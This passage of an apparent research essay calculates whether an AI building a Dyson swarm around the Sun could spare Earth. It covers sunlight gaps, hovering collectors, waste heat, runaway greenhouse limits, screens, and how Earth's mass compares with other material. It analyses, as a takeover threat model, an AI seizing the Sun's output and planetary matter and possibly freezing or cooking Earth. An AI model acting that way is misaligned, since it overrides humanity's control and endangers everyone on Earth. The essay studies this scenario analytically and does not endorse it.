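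Opening the gap needs almost no new equipment, because the reference design's mirrors must already point accurately to concentrate sunlight onto heat engines. The collectors don't have to coordinate with their neighbours, since each one needs only Earth's position. The heat engines are bulkier than the mirrors and would still cast shadows. If they made up one percent of the swarm's area, Earth would lose about one percent of its sunlight, which would leave it habitable.

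Sunlight pushes a collector outwards with about 0.02 percent of the force of the Sun's gravity. A collector that turns edge-on loses that push for a few hours, which changes its speed by about 0.1 metres per second and makes its distance from the Sun swing by some 130 kilometres either way (own calculation). This swing needs correcting because it might matter in a crowded swarm. For heavy orbiting collectors like those of the reference design, turning edge-on still looks like the way to keep Earth lit with the fewest resources.

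### Collectors that hover

A statite is a collector so light that the pressure of sunlight holds it up against the Sun's gravity, so it doesn't need to orbit. It can stay above or below Earth's orbital plane indefinitely, which makes the exclusion band possible. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki (2026) calls floating collectors an elegant way to cover the high latitudes, where orbiting collectors would have to cross each other's paths.

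Statites are hard to make light enough to hover. Gravity and the pressure of sunlight both weaken with the square of the distance from the Sun, so a statite needs the same mass per square metre wherever it hovers. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) puts the limit for a perfect mirror facing the Sun at 1.53 grams per square metre, about a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. A surface that absorbs sunlight gets only half the push, so its limit is about 0.77 grams. The reference design is some 2,600 times too heavy to hover as a mirror. By Drescher's account, Armstrong and Sandberg's thinner film would weigh about 10²¹ kilograms in all, or 24 grams per square metre, which is still about 16 times too heavy.

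Aluminium would be light enough. McInnes notes that a film 15 nanometres thick still reflects, and it weighs only 0.04 grams per square metre. The rest of the allowance would have to cover struts, steering and whatever turns light into power. Building this way would save a great deal of material, because a complete sphere of mirrors at the limit would weigh only 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass (own calculation).

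McInnes also describes a design between orbiting and hovering. Sunlight pushes a tilted mirror sideways, which can hold it in a circular path entirely above or below the plane of Earth's orbit. The AI can then stack the paths in parallel instead of tilting them across one another. Just outside the exclusion band, a mirror can stay on such a path if it weighs no more than about 80 grams per square metre. At 30 degrees from the plane, the limit falls to about 2 grams (own calculation). The thin film could therefore cover only a narrow strip on either side of the band.

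Statites cannot let sunlight through to Earth by turning edge-on. A hovering collector in Earth's plane would spend up to 21 hours in the gap, and if it turned edge-on for that long, it would fall 110,000 kilometres towards the Sun and reach a speed of nearly three kilometres per second (own calculation). An AI with a swarm of statites would have to accept the loss of 0.7 percent or fill the band with ordinary orbiting collectors that turn edge-on, which would bring the loss back down to roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

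### Mirrors and lamps

The AI could also close the gap and deliver light to Earth some other way. A question on the LessWrong forum, *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, cites a commenter's remark that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources, but nobody there estimated the amount.

Mirrors do not make the opening much smaller. As Lacki explains, no passive arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight look brighter than the Sun's surface. To replace the Sun, a mirror must therefore look at least as large in Earth's sky as the Sun does. A flat mirror also spreads its light. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it reflects a cone with an angular radius of 0.27 degrees, which is 1.4 million kilometres wide after the light travels another AU, so nearly all of the light misses Earth. A flat mirror at Mercury's distance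 would have to reflect as much light as a simple gap lets through.

With mirrors, the AI can choose where the opening goes. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, but any orbit tilted by less than about 89 degrees avoids a small opening over the Sun's pole. The AI could leave a permanent hole there, about 0.8 degrees in radius as seen from the Sun, and hold a mirror 1 AU above it to reflect the light to Earth. The mirror would need a radius of about 980,000 kilometres, larger than the Sun's, and would use 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output (own calculation). It would have to be nearly as light as a statite and turn through the year to follow Earth. The AI would also need mirrors above both poles, or the light would never reach Antarctica.

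Better optics could reduce the waste. Lacki mentions a telescope used backwards, which takes in light through a small opening and sends it out through a large one in a narrower beam. In principle, an AI could use this method to direct all of the light at Earth, which would require no more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The outgoing mirror would still have to look as large as the Sun from Earth.

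The limit on brightness doesn't apply to lamps, because they use electrical power to make new light. Perfect lamps emitting three times Earth's share of sunlight would use 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, and half-efficient lamps would use 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ (own calculation). A gap uses less power than lamps only if outer collectors catch the light that misses Earth. A plain gap loses 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, about 10,000 times as much as perfect lamps would use.

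Lighting Earth with lamps would appeal to an AI that wants to sacrifice as little as possible, and it would let the swarm use any orbits. But Earth would then depend on machinery producing 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts without interruption. If the lamps failed, the whole planet would go dark at once, whereas the light would fade gradually if collectors in a swarm with a gap began to fail.

### Swarms that nobody coordinates

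A Dyson swarm might grow without an overall plan, as one group of machines after another adds collectors. Some collectors would then pass through the shade of others. Wright describes such a swarm by its optical depth, τ, the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. If the orbits are random, the swarm catches a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight, and the remaining e^(−τ) gets through in every direction, including toward Earth. The table applies the formula to four swarms (own calculation).

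| Optical depth | Output captured | Sunlight reaching Earth | Effect on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 4% | 96% | Lower end of the habitable range |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | Oceans freeze over in about 26 years |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | Oceans freeze over in under 20 years |
| 21.5 | All but 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of normal | Darkness |

The reference design has exactly enough collectors to cover its sphere once, so τ = 1. If they were spread at random, they would miss more than a third of the Sun's light, but Earth would still freeze. An AI that did not steer its collectors could cover only about 4 percent of the sphere before it endangered Earth, so sparing the planet would mean giving up the other 96 percent of the Sun's output.

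The same formula shows that a proper gap loses little light compared with other losses. Wright calculates that a swarm on random orbits makes the best use of its material at an optical depth (τ) of a few, because collectors added beyond that mostly shade existing ones. At τ = 3, the swarm lets 5 percent of the light escape, about 3,600 times as much as a gap for Earth would. To miss no more than Earth's share of sunlight, it would need enough collectors to cover the sphere 21.5 times. Without deliberate steering, though, the light that a swarm misses escapes evenly in all directions, and hardly any of it reaches Earth.

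### Keeping the gap open

Drescher points out that the gap would not last without maintenance, because collectors would fail and drift. If the AI stopped replacing them, the swarm would slowly begin to block Earth's light. If one percent of the reference design's collectors lost control and stayed facing the Sun, Earth would lose about one percent of its sunlight and cool by roughly 1.5 °C.

Collisions would become a problem much sooner. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) estimates how long an unguided swarm would survive. In a complete swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun, each collector can expect a collision within about 58 days. But fragments from the first collisions strike other collectors and make more fragments, so the swarm breaks up in a little over two days. At Mercury's distance, the corresponding times are about two weeks and six hours (own calculation from Lacki's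 formulas). Collectors there move at about 150 times the speed at which structures as strong as today's satellites shatter. Lacki puts the limit for any material held together by chemical bonds at 11 kilometres per second, so no ordinary substance would survive a collision at full orbital speed.

More orderly orbits help only for a while. To keep orbits from crossing, Lacki suggests giving each belt of collectors its own distance from the Sun and tilting neighbouring belts at nearly the same angle. If the AI packs the belts more closely than this allows, every collector needs an engine and navigation to pass between the others. The planets also distort the orbits. Jupiter does so in about 150,000 years at Earth's distance, and Jupiter and Venus each take around 600,000 years at Mercury's distance (own calculation). Uneven pressure from sunlight could distort the orbits of the reference design's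 collectors in as little as 200 years, and those of the thin film in about one year. The AI could also use this pressure to steer, so light collectors might need no fuel to avoid collisions.

Hovering collectors, or statites, avoid most collisions because they barely move relative to one another. But Lacki notes that a statite loses lift if it tilts or if meteoroids chip its surface. The slowly brightening Sun would also blow away an unattended swarm within about 100,000 years. McInnes found that a dense cloud of statites could hold itself in place, because those that drift outwards fall into the shade of others, receive less light pressure and sink back. That model assumes a uniform cloud with no gap.

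The AI would have to do nearly all of this upkeep even if it didn't spare Earth. If one orbiting collector stopped responding and nothing moved out of its way, it would hit another within about two weeks, so any working swarm must track, steer and replace its parts. Leaving a gap for Earth adds one more instruction to the system that controls the swarm.

An accident could still darken Earth while the gap remained open, because dust would drift into it. A sheet half a millimetre thick can cover hundreds of times its original area when ground into grains one micrometre in radius. By Lacki's formula, if collisions turned one ten-thousandth of the reference design into such dust and spread it evenly, the dust would block nearly 4 percent of Earth's sunlight. If one percent of the swarm became dust, it would block about 98 percent (own calculation). Sunlight blows iron grains out of the solar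 system only when they are smaller than about 0.15 micrometres, so larger grains would keep shading Earth until further collisions ground them down.

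## Heat from the swarm: would Earth freeze or overheat?

The gap controls how much sunlight reaches Earth, but the swarm also gives off heat. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects the biosphere to "freeze over" once an AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere or rips it apart. The online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It*, warns that infrared from the swarm's solar panels would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. These predictions can both be right because they describe different cases. Soares has in mind a Sun that no longer lights Earth, while the supplement's warning comes in a note about leaving a gap, which would expose Earth to both sunlight and the swarm's heat. The outcome also depends on what the AI does with the energy it captures.

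### Where the captured energy goes

Suppose a collector turns a third of its sunlight into electricity and sends it to a computer. The other two thirds heat the collector immediately. The computer then turns the electricity into heat, because current warms its circuits and erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A better solar cell would let the AI compute more, but the total heat would stay the same. Factories and vehicles also eventually turn their energy into heat through friction.

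Wright concludes that a long-lived Dyson sphere that uses its energy on the spot must radiate away all the power it receives. Its temperature then depends only on the star and the distance:

T = T_sun × √(R_sun / R)

For the reference design this gives 633 K, or 360 °C (own calculation). The waste heat from a swarm of any construction would be detectable (*The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026).

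The swarm cannot avoid this by storing energy in its own structure. Wright notes that a sphere that tried would soon hold enough energy to break its material apart. If the reference design kept all the sunlight it caught as heat, it would hold enough energy to vaporise its own iron in about an hour, and enough to escape the Sun's gravity within six days (own calculation).

The swarm stays cooler if it beams some of its energy away as radio or converts it into antimatter, even if the antimatter stays in the swarm, according to Wright. He finds that a perfect machine could export at most 1 − (R_sun/R)^(2/3) of the sunlight's energy, or about 95 percent at Mercury's distance. The remaining 5 percent has to leave as heat to carry away the entropy that arrived with the sunlight. For work done inside the swarm, the limit is 1 − √(R_sun/R), or 89 percent, and an engine tuned for maximum power would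 reach about 67 percent (own calculation from Wright's formulas). The reference design's one third is well within these limits.

An AI might have few long-running uses that take energy away instead of releasing it as heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume their probe launchers are 50% efficient, so only a sixth of the captured sunlight would leave as the probes' kinetic energy, and the launches would take six hours at most. Taking the Sun apart would absorb energy for much longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on eating the sun* says the energy binding the Sun together equals around 20 million years of its output, and adds that taking it apart quickly would probably produce a lot of waste heat.

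The AI could also move the heat elsewhere within the solar system. If it beamed a third of the Sun's power to computers spread around the Sun at Jupiter's distance, and they radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would absorb only about 4 watts per square metre from them (own calculation).

### Earth's temperature in each case

Take a swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiates all its energy evenly in every direction. By the time the infrared reaches Earth, it carries 1,361 watts per square metre, the same as the sunlight it replaced. Averaged over the whole planet, that is 340 watts per square metre. Earth reflects about 29 percent of sunlight but absorbs nearly all infrared of this kind, so it would take in the full 340 instead of today's 240. Its effective temperature would be

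T = (340 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 278 K

A swarm with no gap would therefore give Earth more heat than the Sun does now, but no light. The table gives results from the same formula for other cases (own calculation).

| Swarm inside Earth's orbit | Sunlight on Earth | Power absorbed (W/m²) | Effective temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (today) | Yes | 240 | 255 K (−18 °C) |
| No gap, all energy returns as heat | No | 340 | 278 K (5 °C) |
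| No gap, one third exported | No | 227 | 251 K (−22 °C) |
| No gap, 95% exported | No | 18 | 133 K (−140 °C) |
| Gap, all energy returns as heat | Yes | 580 | 318 K (45 °C) |
| Gap, one third exported | Yes | 467 | 301 K (28 °C) |

A LessWrong commenter guessed that Earth's surface would average −60 °C if the swarm had no gap and exported a third of its energy. To be that cold, Earth would have to reflect about half the infrared that reaches it, but ice, water and moist air absorb almost all of it.

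These are effective temperatures, and the greenhouse effect that now keeps the surface 33 degrees warmer depends on sunlight passing through the air to heat the ground. The air would absorb most of the infrared from a swarm high in the atmosphere. *On the radiative equilibrium of irradiated planetary atmospheres* (Guillot, 2010) gives a formula for a planet's temperature at each depth, based on how strongly its air absorbs incoming and outgoing radiation. Guillot derived it for giant planets close to their stars, and it treats all infrared alike. If the air absorbs incoming and outgoing radiation equally well, the formula gives almost the same temperature at every height, about 2 percent below the effective temperature (own calculation).

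If the swarm blocked all sunlight but radiated all the energy it captured as heat, Earth's surface would average about 274 K, just above freezing. The real figure might be a little higher, because some of the infrared would reach the ground at wavelengths that air lets through. The swarm would look like a disc 46 degrees across, so Earth would still have warm days and cold nights, and the poles would be colder than the tropics. Parts of the ocean might stay liquid, but nothing that depends on photosynthesis would survive. If the AI exported more than about 7 percent of the energy, the effective temperature would drop below freezing (own calculation). For Earth to freeze as Soares describes, the AI would therefore have to send a good share of its energy away, store it by taking the Sun apart, or aim its waste heat elsewhere.

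### Sunlight and infrared together

A swarm with a gap would overheat Earth. A warmer ocean puts more water vapour into the air, and water vapour blocks infrared, so a wet planet can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre to space (*The Runaway Greenhouse*, 2012). If it absorbs more than that, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) gives a range of 280 to 310 watts per square metre for planets of Earth's mass and adopts 295. With a gap and all of the swarm's heat, Earth would absorb 580, nearly twice the limit. Even if the AI exported a third of its energy, Earth would still absorb 467.

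The first case is close to that of a real planet, GJ 12 b, an Earth-sized world orbiting a small red star. It receives about 573 watts per square metre averaged over its surface. When Kane and Miles simulated it with an Earth-like atmosphere, it never reached a balance between incoming and outgoing energy. With a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere like Venus's, it settled into a stable state.

These limits assume heating by starlight, which reaches deeper into the air than a swarm's infrared would. Infrared absorbed high up could escape again without passing through the moist lower air. In a rough check using Guillot's formula, the swarm's infrared would still add about 317 watts per square metre to the 390 or so that the surface now radiates, bringing the average surface temperature to 334 K, or 61 °C (own calculation). That figure leaves out the extra water vapour from the warmer ocean, which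 would make the surface hotter still. The warning in *If Anyone Builds It* is right even without this extra heating.

At 285 watts per square metre above the limit, the oceans would take about 800 years to evaporate. But the top 70 metres, which heat up first, would initially warm by about one degree every ten days once the swarm was complete (own calculation).

This balance treats the swarm as a point, although it would be more than a third as wide as Earth's orbit. Correcting for its size adds about 4 percent to the infrared Earth absorbs, which warms Earth by 3 K in the case with no gap (own calculation). The balance also leaves out clouds, winds and the small part of the infrared that Earth would reflect. None of these is likely to change which cases freeze and which overheat, except perhaps the one already close to freezing.

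### How much infrared Earth could take

One percent of the swarm's infrared would add 3.4 watts per square metre. That would warm Earth by about 2 °C if infrared warmed the surface as effectively as sunlight does, but the warming would probably be somewhat less because infrared is absorbed higher in the atmosphere. The AI would have to block 99.7 percent of the infrared to add no more than 1 watt per square metre, which is Earth's current energy imbalance (own calculation).

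A runaway greenhouse would need much more. By the limits Kane and Miles quote, it would begin once Earth received between 12 and 21 percent of the swarm's infrared. The margin is smaller in models that count incoming sunlight and let clouds and reflection change as the planet warms. Kane and Miles cite one-dimensional models in which the runaway starts with 6 percent more sunlight than today. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) uses a three-dimensional model and puts the threshold at about 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, 10 percent above today's 341. If Earth kept reflecting the same share of sunlight, these thresholds would correspond to about 4 and 7 percent of the swarm's infrared (own calculation).

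The AI could offset a small leak by narrowing the gap. Cutting Earth's sunlight by 1.4 percent would offset a 1 percent leak, and a 4 percent cut would offset a leak of nearly 3 percent (own calculation). A leak of a few percent may therefore be tolerable if the AI controls both the leak and the gap. Without this offset, the leak should stay below about 1 percent.

The AI would need to have Earth's protection in place early. If the reference design left a gap but radiated heat in all directions, Earth would receive 1 percent of the full amount when the swarm was 1 percent complete. At the growth rate near the end of construction, the swarm would reach that point about 4.7 years before completion (own calculation).

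Yudkowsky's estimate does not include this protection. It covers only a hole that lets sunlight "not transformed to infrared" reach Earth. Earth would still receive infrared from the collectors around the hole.

### Swarms beyond Earth's orbit

An AI could avoid blocking Earth's sunlight by building the swarm outside Earth's orbit, but the swarm would then surround Earth and heat it. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied a sphere made of solar cells, which work poorly when hot. He concluded that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue, and that even that sphere would warm the planet enough to require some form of climate control.

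In his energy-balance model, the solar cells absorb part of the light that falls on them, and a black outer layer radiates their heat into space. According to pv magazine, a complete sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 400 K and could turn at most 25 percent of the sunlight into electricity. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K.

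Simple physics supports that location. A closed shell of radius R must radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, so each square metre emits L/(4πR²), where L is the solar luminosity. Its inner surface is at least as hot, and the same flux fills the space inside. For a shell at Earth's distance, the flux is 1,361 watts per square metre, which corresponds to 394 K, or 139 K above Earth's present 255 K. Adding the sunlight that Earth would still absorb brings Earth to 410 K. The hottest case in the table for a swarm that radiates evenly from inside Earth's orbit is 63 K above today, so such a swarm could not produce 140 K of warming (own calculation).

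Earth would receive four times as much infrared from a shell just outside its orbit as from a swarm inside it, because the heat would come from every direction instead of one. A larger shell would heat Earth less. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, where Dyson placed his shell in 1960, the infrared flux would be 340 watts per square metre, and Earth would absorb 580 in all, as in the worst case for a swarm inside its orbit. A complete shell would have to be about 5 AU out, near Jupiter's orbit, to keep the total below the 295-watt limit, and about 20 AU out to add no more than 3.4 watts per square metre (own calculation).

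Peters proposed a partial sphere instead. It would orbit at 2.13 AU and cover 22 percent of the sky as seen from the Sun. It would produce 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, about 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. The sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about two fifths of Mercury's mass, in a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, about the same as in an ordinary solar panel.

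The small warming depends on the panels radiating mainly outwards. If they radiated equally from both faces, Earth would absorb about 33 more watts per square metre, and its effective temperature would rise by about 8 K. Warming would stay under 3 K only if the panels sent no more than about a sixth of their heat inwards (own calculation). The black outer layer in Peters's model would help them radiate outwards.

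For an AI that wants as much power as possible, Peters's partial sphere would be a very inefficient way to protect Earth. It has 6.7 times the collecting area of the reference design but produces an eighth as much usable power. These figures are for solar cells operating without endangering Earth, and an AI that could shield the planet from infrared would not be limited to them.

An AI that mainly computes would still have a reason to build far from the Sun. Colder computers release less heat for each bit they erase, so they can do more computing with the same energy. In Wright's analysis, a swarm's maximum computing rate is proportional to √(R/R_sun) − 1, where R is its distance from the Sun's center and R_sun is the Sun's radius. By that formula, a complete swarm at 2.13 AU could do 2.5 times as much computing as one at Mercury's distance, but would need 30 times the area (own calculation).

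Inside a complete shell, making the inner faces poor emitters of infrared would not protect Earth. The infrared they emitted would reflect from one face to another and build up until the space inside was as hot as the shell, leaving Earth no cold sky to radiate into. In a partial swarm, the infrared could escape through the openings. If the inner faces at 2.13 AU emitted 2 percent as much infrared as a black surface, the swarm could cover about a third of the sky before it added 3.4 watts per square metre at Earth, and about nine tenths before it passed the 295-watt limit (own calculation).

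In principle, optical circulators, which let light pass one way but not back along the same path, could keep even a complete shell from heating Earth. In Wright's scheme, each collector takes in light from the Sun's side, sends its own heat outwards, and passes only the faint radiation of deep space inwards. Wright uses circulators to show what physics allows and does not offer a design for building them across a whole swarm. The AI could more simply collect sunlight close to the Sun and beam the power to cold computers far beyond Earth.

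The extra collectors just beyond Earth, which would catch sunlight that comes through the gap and misses the planet, would also heat the planet. If they sat 1.5 million kilometres behind Earth and radiated equally from both faces, they would add roughly 37 watts per square metre, bringing Earth close to the lower estimates of the runaway limit (own calculation). They would have to send nearly all their heat away from Earth. Coatings that absorb sunlight but emit little infrared would help, since these collectors fill only part of Earth's sky.

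### Radiators turned edge-on

For a swarm inside Earth's orbit, the AI could keep almost all of the radiators' heat away from Earth by making them thin and flat and turning them edge-on to the planet. A thin, flat radiator gives off most of its heat from its two faces and almost none along its own plane. The Sun, Earth and any one collector always lie in a common plane, so a radiator in that plane is edge-on to the Sun as well as Earth and absorbs almost no sunlight. The radiator has to turn as Earth and the collector move, to stay in that plane.

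The radiators do not have to be pointed very precisely. One that tilts out of line by an angle δ sends Earth 2 sin δ times as much heat as one that radiates evenly in all directions, so an average error of 0.3 degrees lets through about 1 percent of that heat. The edge also gives off heat, and a radiator one metre wide could be 5 millimetres thick before its edge leaked another 1 percent (own calculation). As with opening the gap, the AI would mostly be adding a target to a control system that the collectors need anyway. It would lose almost no cooling, because Earth fills less than a billionth of the sky seen from most of the swarm.

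The mirrors are a harder problem than the radiators. A good silver mirror absorbs about 5 percent of the sunlight that hits it. In a complete swarm, that heat has to leave through the outer side. If it left evenly, Earth would absorb about 17 watts per square metre and, by the same rule as for sunlight, warm by about 11 °C (own calculation). The AI would need better mirrors, or pipes to carry the heat to the edge-on radiators.

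Exporting the energy would have the same problem. Even if a perfect machine exported 95 percent of the Sun's power and radiated the rest evenly, Earth would receive 18 watts per square metre from it. If the swarm also left a gap for sunlight, Earth would stay below most estimates of the runaway limit but still warm by around 11 °C (own calculation).

### A screen between Earth and the Sun

The AI could also leave the swarm as it is and put a reflecting screen in front of Earth. A natural place is the balance point between Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres from the planet, where Matloff's sunshade would go. From Earth, the reference swarm reaches 22.8 degrees to either side of the Sun. To hide it all, the screen needs a radius of

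1.5 × 10⁹ m × tan 22.8° ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ m

The screen would be nearly as wide as the Sun, with an area of 1.25 × 10¹⁸ square metres, about 0.003 percent of the reference swarm's. If it weighed as much per square metre as the swarm, it would take 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of material, or 0.0015 percent of Mercury's mass. Near the end of construction, the swarm would be adding an area equal to the screen's every 16 minutes (own calculation).

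Sunlight would pass through an opening in the middle, 13,300 kilometres in radius. A little of the swarm around the Sun would also be visible from Earth through the opening, but that part accounts for at most 0.05 percent of the infrared, or less than 0.2 watts per square metre (own calculation). The swarm would still need its own, much larger gap at Mercury's distance.

The screen would work even if it reflected infrared rather poorly. The infrared arrives in a fairly narrow cone, but the screen re-emits what it absorbs in all directions, so only a small part of that reaches Earth. A screen that absorbed 10 percent of the infrared and radiated it equally from both sides would add about 2.6 watts per square metre at Earth, and one that absorbed 2 percent would add about 0.5 (own calculation). Unlike edge-on radiators, the screen also blocks heat from mirrors, engines and broken collectors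 that no longer point the right way.

Holding so large a screen in place would take some effort, because only its centre lies at the balance point and gravity pulls the outer parts towards the middle. To counter that pull, engines on the pieces at the edge would have to supply a velocity change of up to about 2.7 kilometres per second every year (own calculation). The AI could avoid much of that by letting the pieces circle the centre, or by making them so thin that the pressure of the infrared they reflect holds them out. The balance is also unstable along the line between Earth and the Sun, so the pieces would need regular small corrections whatever their design.

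A screen would protect Earth even if some collectors pointed their radiators the wrong way, but a large failure would expose Earth to the swarm's full heat. An AI could combine the screen with correctly pointed radiators. If the radiators sent Earth only 5 percent of that heat, losing the whole screen would add 17 watts per square metre instead of 340, and the AI would have more time to repair it.

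### Using the infrared to save sunlight

The AI could also deliberately let some of its waste heat reach Earth as infrared. This would replace the warmth Earth would lose if a filter passed only the light plants use and blocked the other 63 percent of its sunlight. It would use no extra power, because the AI has to get rid of the heat anyway.

Infrared warms the surface less per watt than sunlight does, so Earth would need more watts of infrared than the watts of sunlight the AI withheld. By Guillot's formula, keeping the surface at its present average temperature would take about 264 watts of infrared per square metre, or 78 percent of what the unshielded swarm would send (own rough calculation). Less sunlight would reach the ground and more heat would be absorbed high in the air, which would probably reduce evaporation and rain, so harvests could suffer even at a normal average temperature.

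The extra sunlight would be about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A plain gap in the swarm at Mercury's distance loses about 50,000 times as much, so an AI trying to lose less sunlight while sparing Earth would do better to start by catching the light that passes around the planet.

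## Earth's matter compared with what else is available

An AI that spares Earth also gives up the planet's 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock, metal and water. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post thinks this would doom people even if the AI cared slightly about them, because it might pay a dollar for someone's survival but not the opportunity cost of leaving Earth in one piece. How much the AI loses by sparing Earth depends on how much other matter it can reach and whether it has a use for more.

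### Earth as a share of each total

*Numbers about the solar system III*, from IMCCE, a Paris institute that calculates the positions of the planets, lists the masses of the Sun, the planets, and each planet together with its moons. Subtracting a planet's mass from the combined mass gives the mass of its moons. Pitjeva (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, calculated the masses of the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt, which lies beyond Neptune, from their gravitational pull on the planets. The table compares Earth with each of these (own calculation). Astronomers call all elements except hydrogen and helium "heavy elements".

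| Total | Mass (kg) | In Earth masses | Earth's mass compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Sun | 1.99 × 10³⁰ | 333,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Heavy elements in the Sun | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 5,200 | 0.02% |
| All eight planets | 2.67 × 10²⁷ | 447 | 0.22% |
| Heavy elements in the four giant planets | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 60–80 | 1.3–1.7% |
| The four rocky planets | 1.18 × 10²⁵ | 1.98 | 51% |
| All moons of the eight planets | 6.4 × 10²³ | 0.11 | 9 times as much |
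| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.02 | 51 times as much |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.0004 | 2,500 times as much |

Earth's mass is negligible compared with the Sun's, but it is about half the total mass of the rocky planets. Including moons, asteroids and Kuiper belt objects lowers Earth's share only slightly, to 48 percent of the matter outside the Sun and the giant planets.

The figures for the giant planets are the least certain, because nobody can sample their interiors. Aguichine, Mousis and Canup (2026), in *Saturn's Formation at the Carbon Dioxide Iceline*, quote 16.5 to 26 Earth masses of heavy elements in Saturn and say Jupiter holds a similar amount. *Formation of Giant Planets* (2025) cites an estimate of 19.1 Earth masses for Saturn, and the models in *The Evolution of Jupiter and Saturn* (2025) require about 25. Uranus and Neptune together total 32 Earth masses, and in most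 models at least four fifths of that is heavy elements. For the Sun, the table uses the heavy-element fraction of 1.55 percent that Aguichine and colleagues adopt for the cloud from which the solar system formed.

### Which elements, and how soon

An AI cannot build mirrors or circuits out of hydrogen and helium, which make up more than nine tenths of Jupiter. If Dyson's shell were built only from Jupiter's heavy elements, it would have about 90 to 140 kilograms per square metre instead of two tonnes (own calculation). *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) also raises composition as a difficulty for spheres meant for people to live on.

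Smith ruled out all four giant planets as a source for his swarm, partly on the grounds that they contain little rock and metal. They contain a large amount, although it is a small proportion of their mass. In Aguichine and colleagues' model, ices make up about half of the solid grains from which the planets grew. If the same holds for the heavy elements in the giants today, they contain 30 to 40 Earth masses of rock and metal.

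Extracting rock from the giant planets would be slow. *Formation of Giant Planets* estimates that Saturn's core weighs 55 Earth masses, but a substantial part of that is hydrogen and helium mixed with the heavy elements. An AI would have to lift and sort the gas to get the rest. It would then have to move the material inward. On the simplest low-energy orbit, material takes about 15 years to fall from Uranus to Mercury's distance from the Sun, 30 years from Neptune and 52 from the Kuiper belt (own calculation). An AI that wants rock within a decade or two therefore has little besides the rocky planets, and Earth makes up half of their mass. If it can wait a few centuries, it can use the giants as well, and if it learns to mine the Sun, it has thousands of Earth masses more.

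The best source also depends on the element needed. Carbon is a good material for dense data storage, and an AI that wanted a lot of it would do better at Saturn, whose atmosphere is nearly ten times as rich in carbon as the gas that formed the Sun. Silicon is harder to find close to the Sun. Mercury is about 30 percent rock, and silicon makes up 29 percent of its crust by weight in the data Smith uses. If the rest of the rock is similar, Mercury has about 2.9 × 10²² kilograms of silicon outside its core (own calculation). The partial sphere of solar cells that Peters proposed needs more than four times as much, so Venus could supply it but Mercury could not, even though Mercury weighs more than the sphere.

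### What a swarm needs

The mirrors of the reference design would weigh 2.8 percent as much as Earth. The thin-film version would weigh 0.017 percent as much as Earth, about the same as Ceres, the largest asteroid.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of Mercury is usable. The table uses the same fraction for every source, with the usable half spread over a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun (own calculation).

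| Source | Mass per square metre of swarm | Thickness as solid iron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid belt | 0.028 kg | 0.004 mm |
| The Moon | 0.87 kg | 0.1 mm |
| Mercury | 3.9 kg | 0.5 mm |
| Mars | 7.6 kg | 1 mm |
| Venus | 58 kg | 7 mm |
| Earth | 71 kg | 9 mm |
| Heavy elements in the giant planets | 4,300–5,700 kg | 0.5–0.7 m |

The thin film needs about 0.024 kilograms per square metre, so the asteroid belt would be barely enough, as would roughly the top nine kilometres of Mercury. The Moon has enough matter for more than thirty such films, but not enough for the reference design. Using the Moon would shrink Earth's tides to about a third of their present size. If the AI spares the Moon as well as Earth, it gives up 1.2 percent more matter.

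Even if the AI were free to use Earth's matter, Earth would be a poor place to start. The escape speeds in Solar Views' *Sun, Planet and Satellite Data* imply that lifting a kilogram off Earth takes 63 megajoules, against 9 for Mercury and 2.8 for the Moon. Sunlight is also 6.7 times weaker at Earth's distance than at Mercury's. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a square metre of collector could power the lifting of about 1,060 kilograms a year off Mercury, 510 off the Moon, and only 23 off Earth. A swarm built from Earth's matter alone would double about every 21 months, compared with under ten months for one built from the Moon's and eight and a half for Mercury's (own calculation, leaving out Earth's atmosphere). These figures apply to an industry that already works in space. An AI that starts on Earth would still have to launch its first machines from there.

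### When Earth's matter starts to count

Once a swarm catches all the Sun's light, more collectors add no power. Extra matter is useful only if the AI wants something heavier than a collector, or something besides energy.

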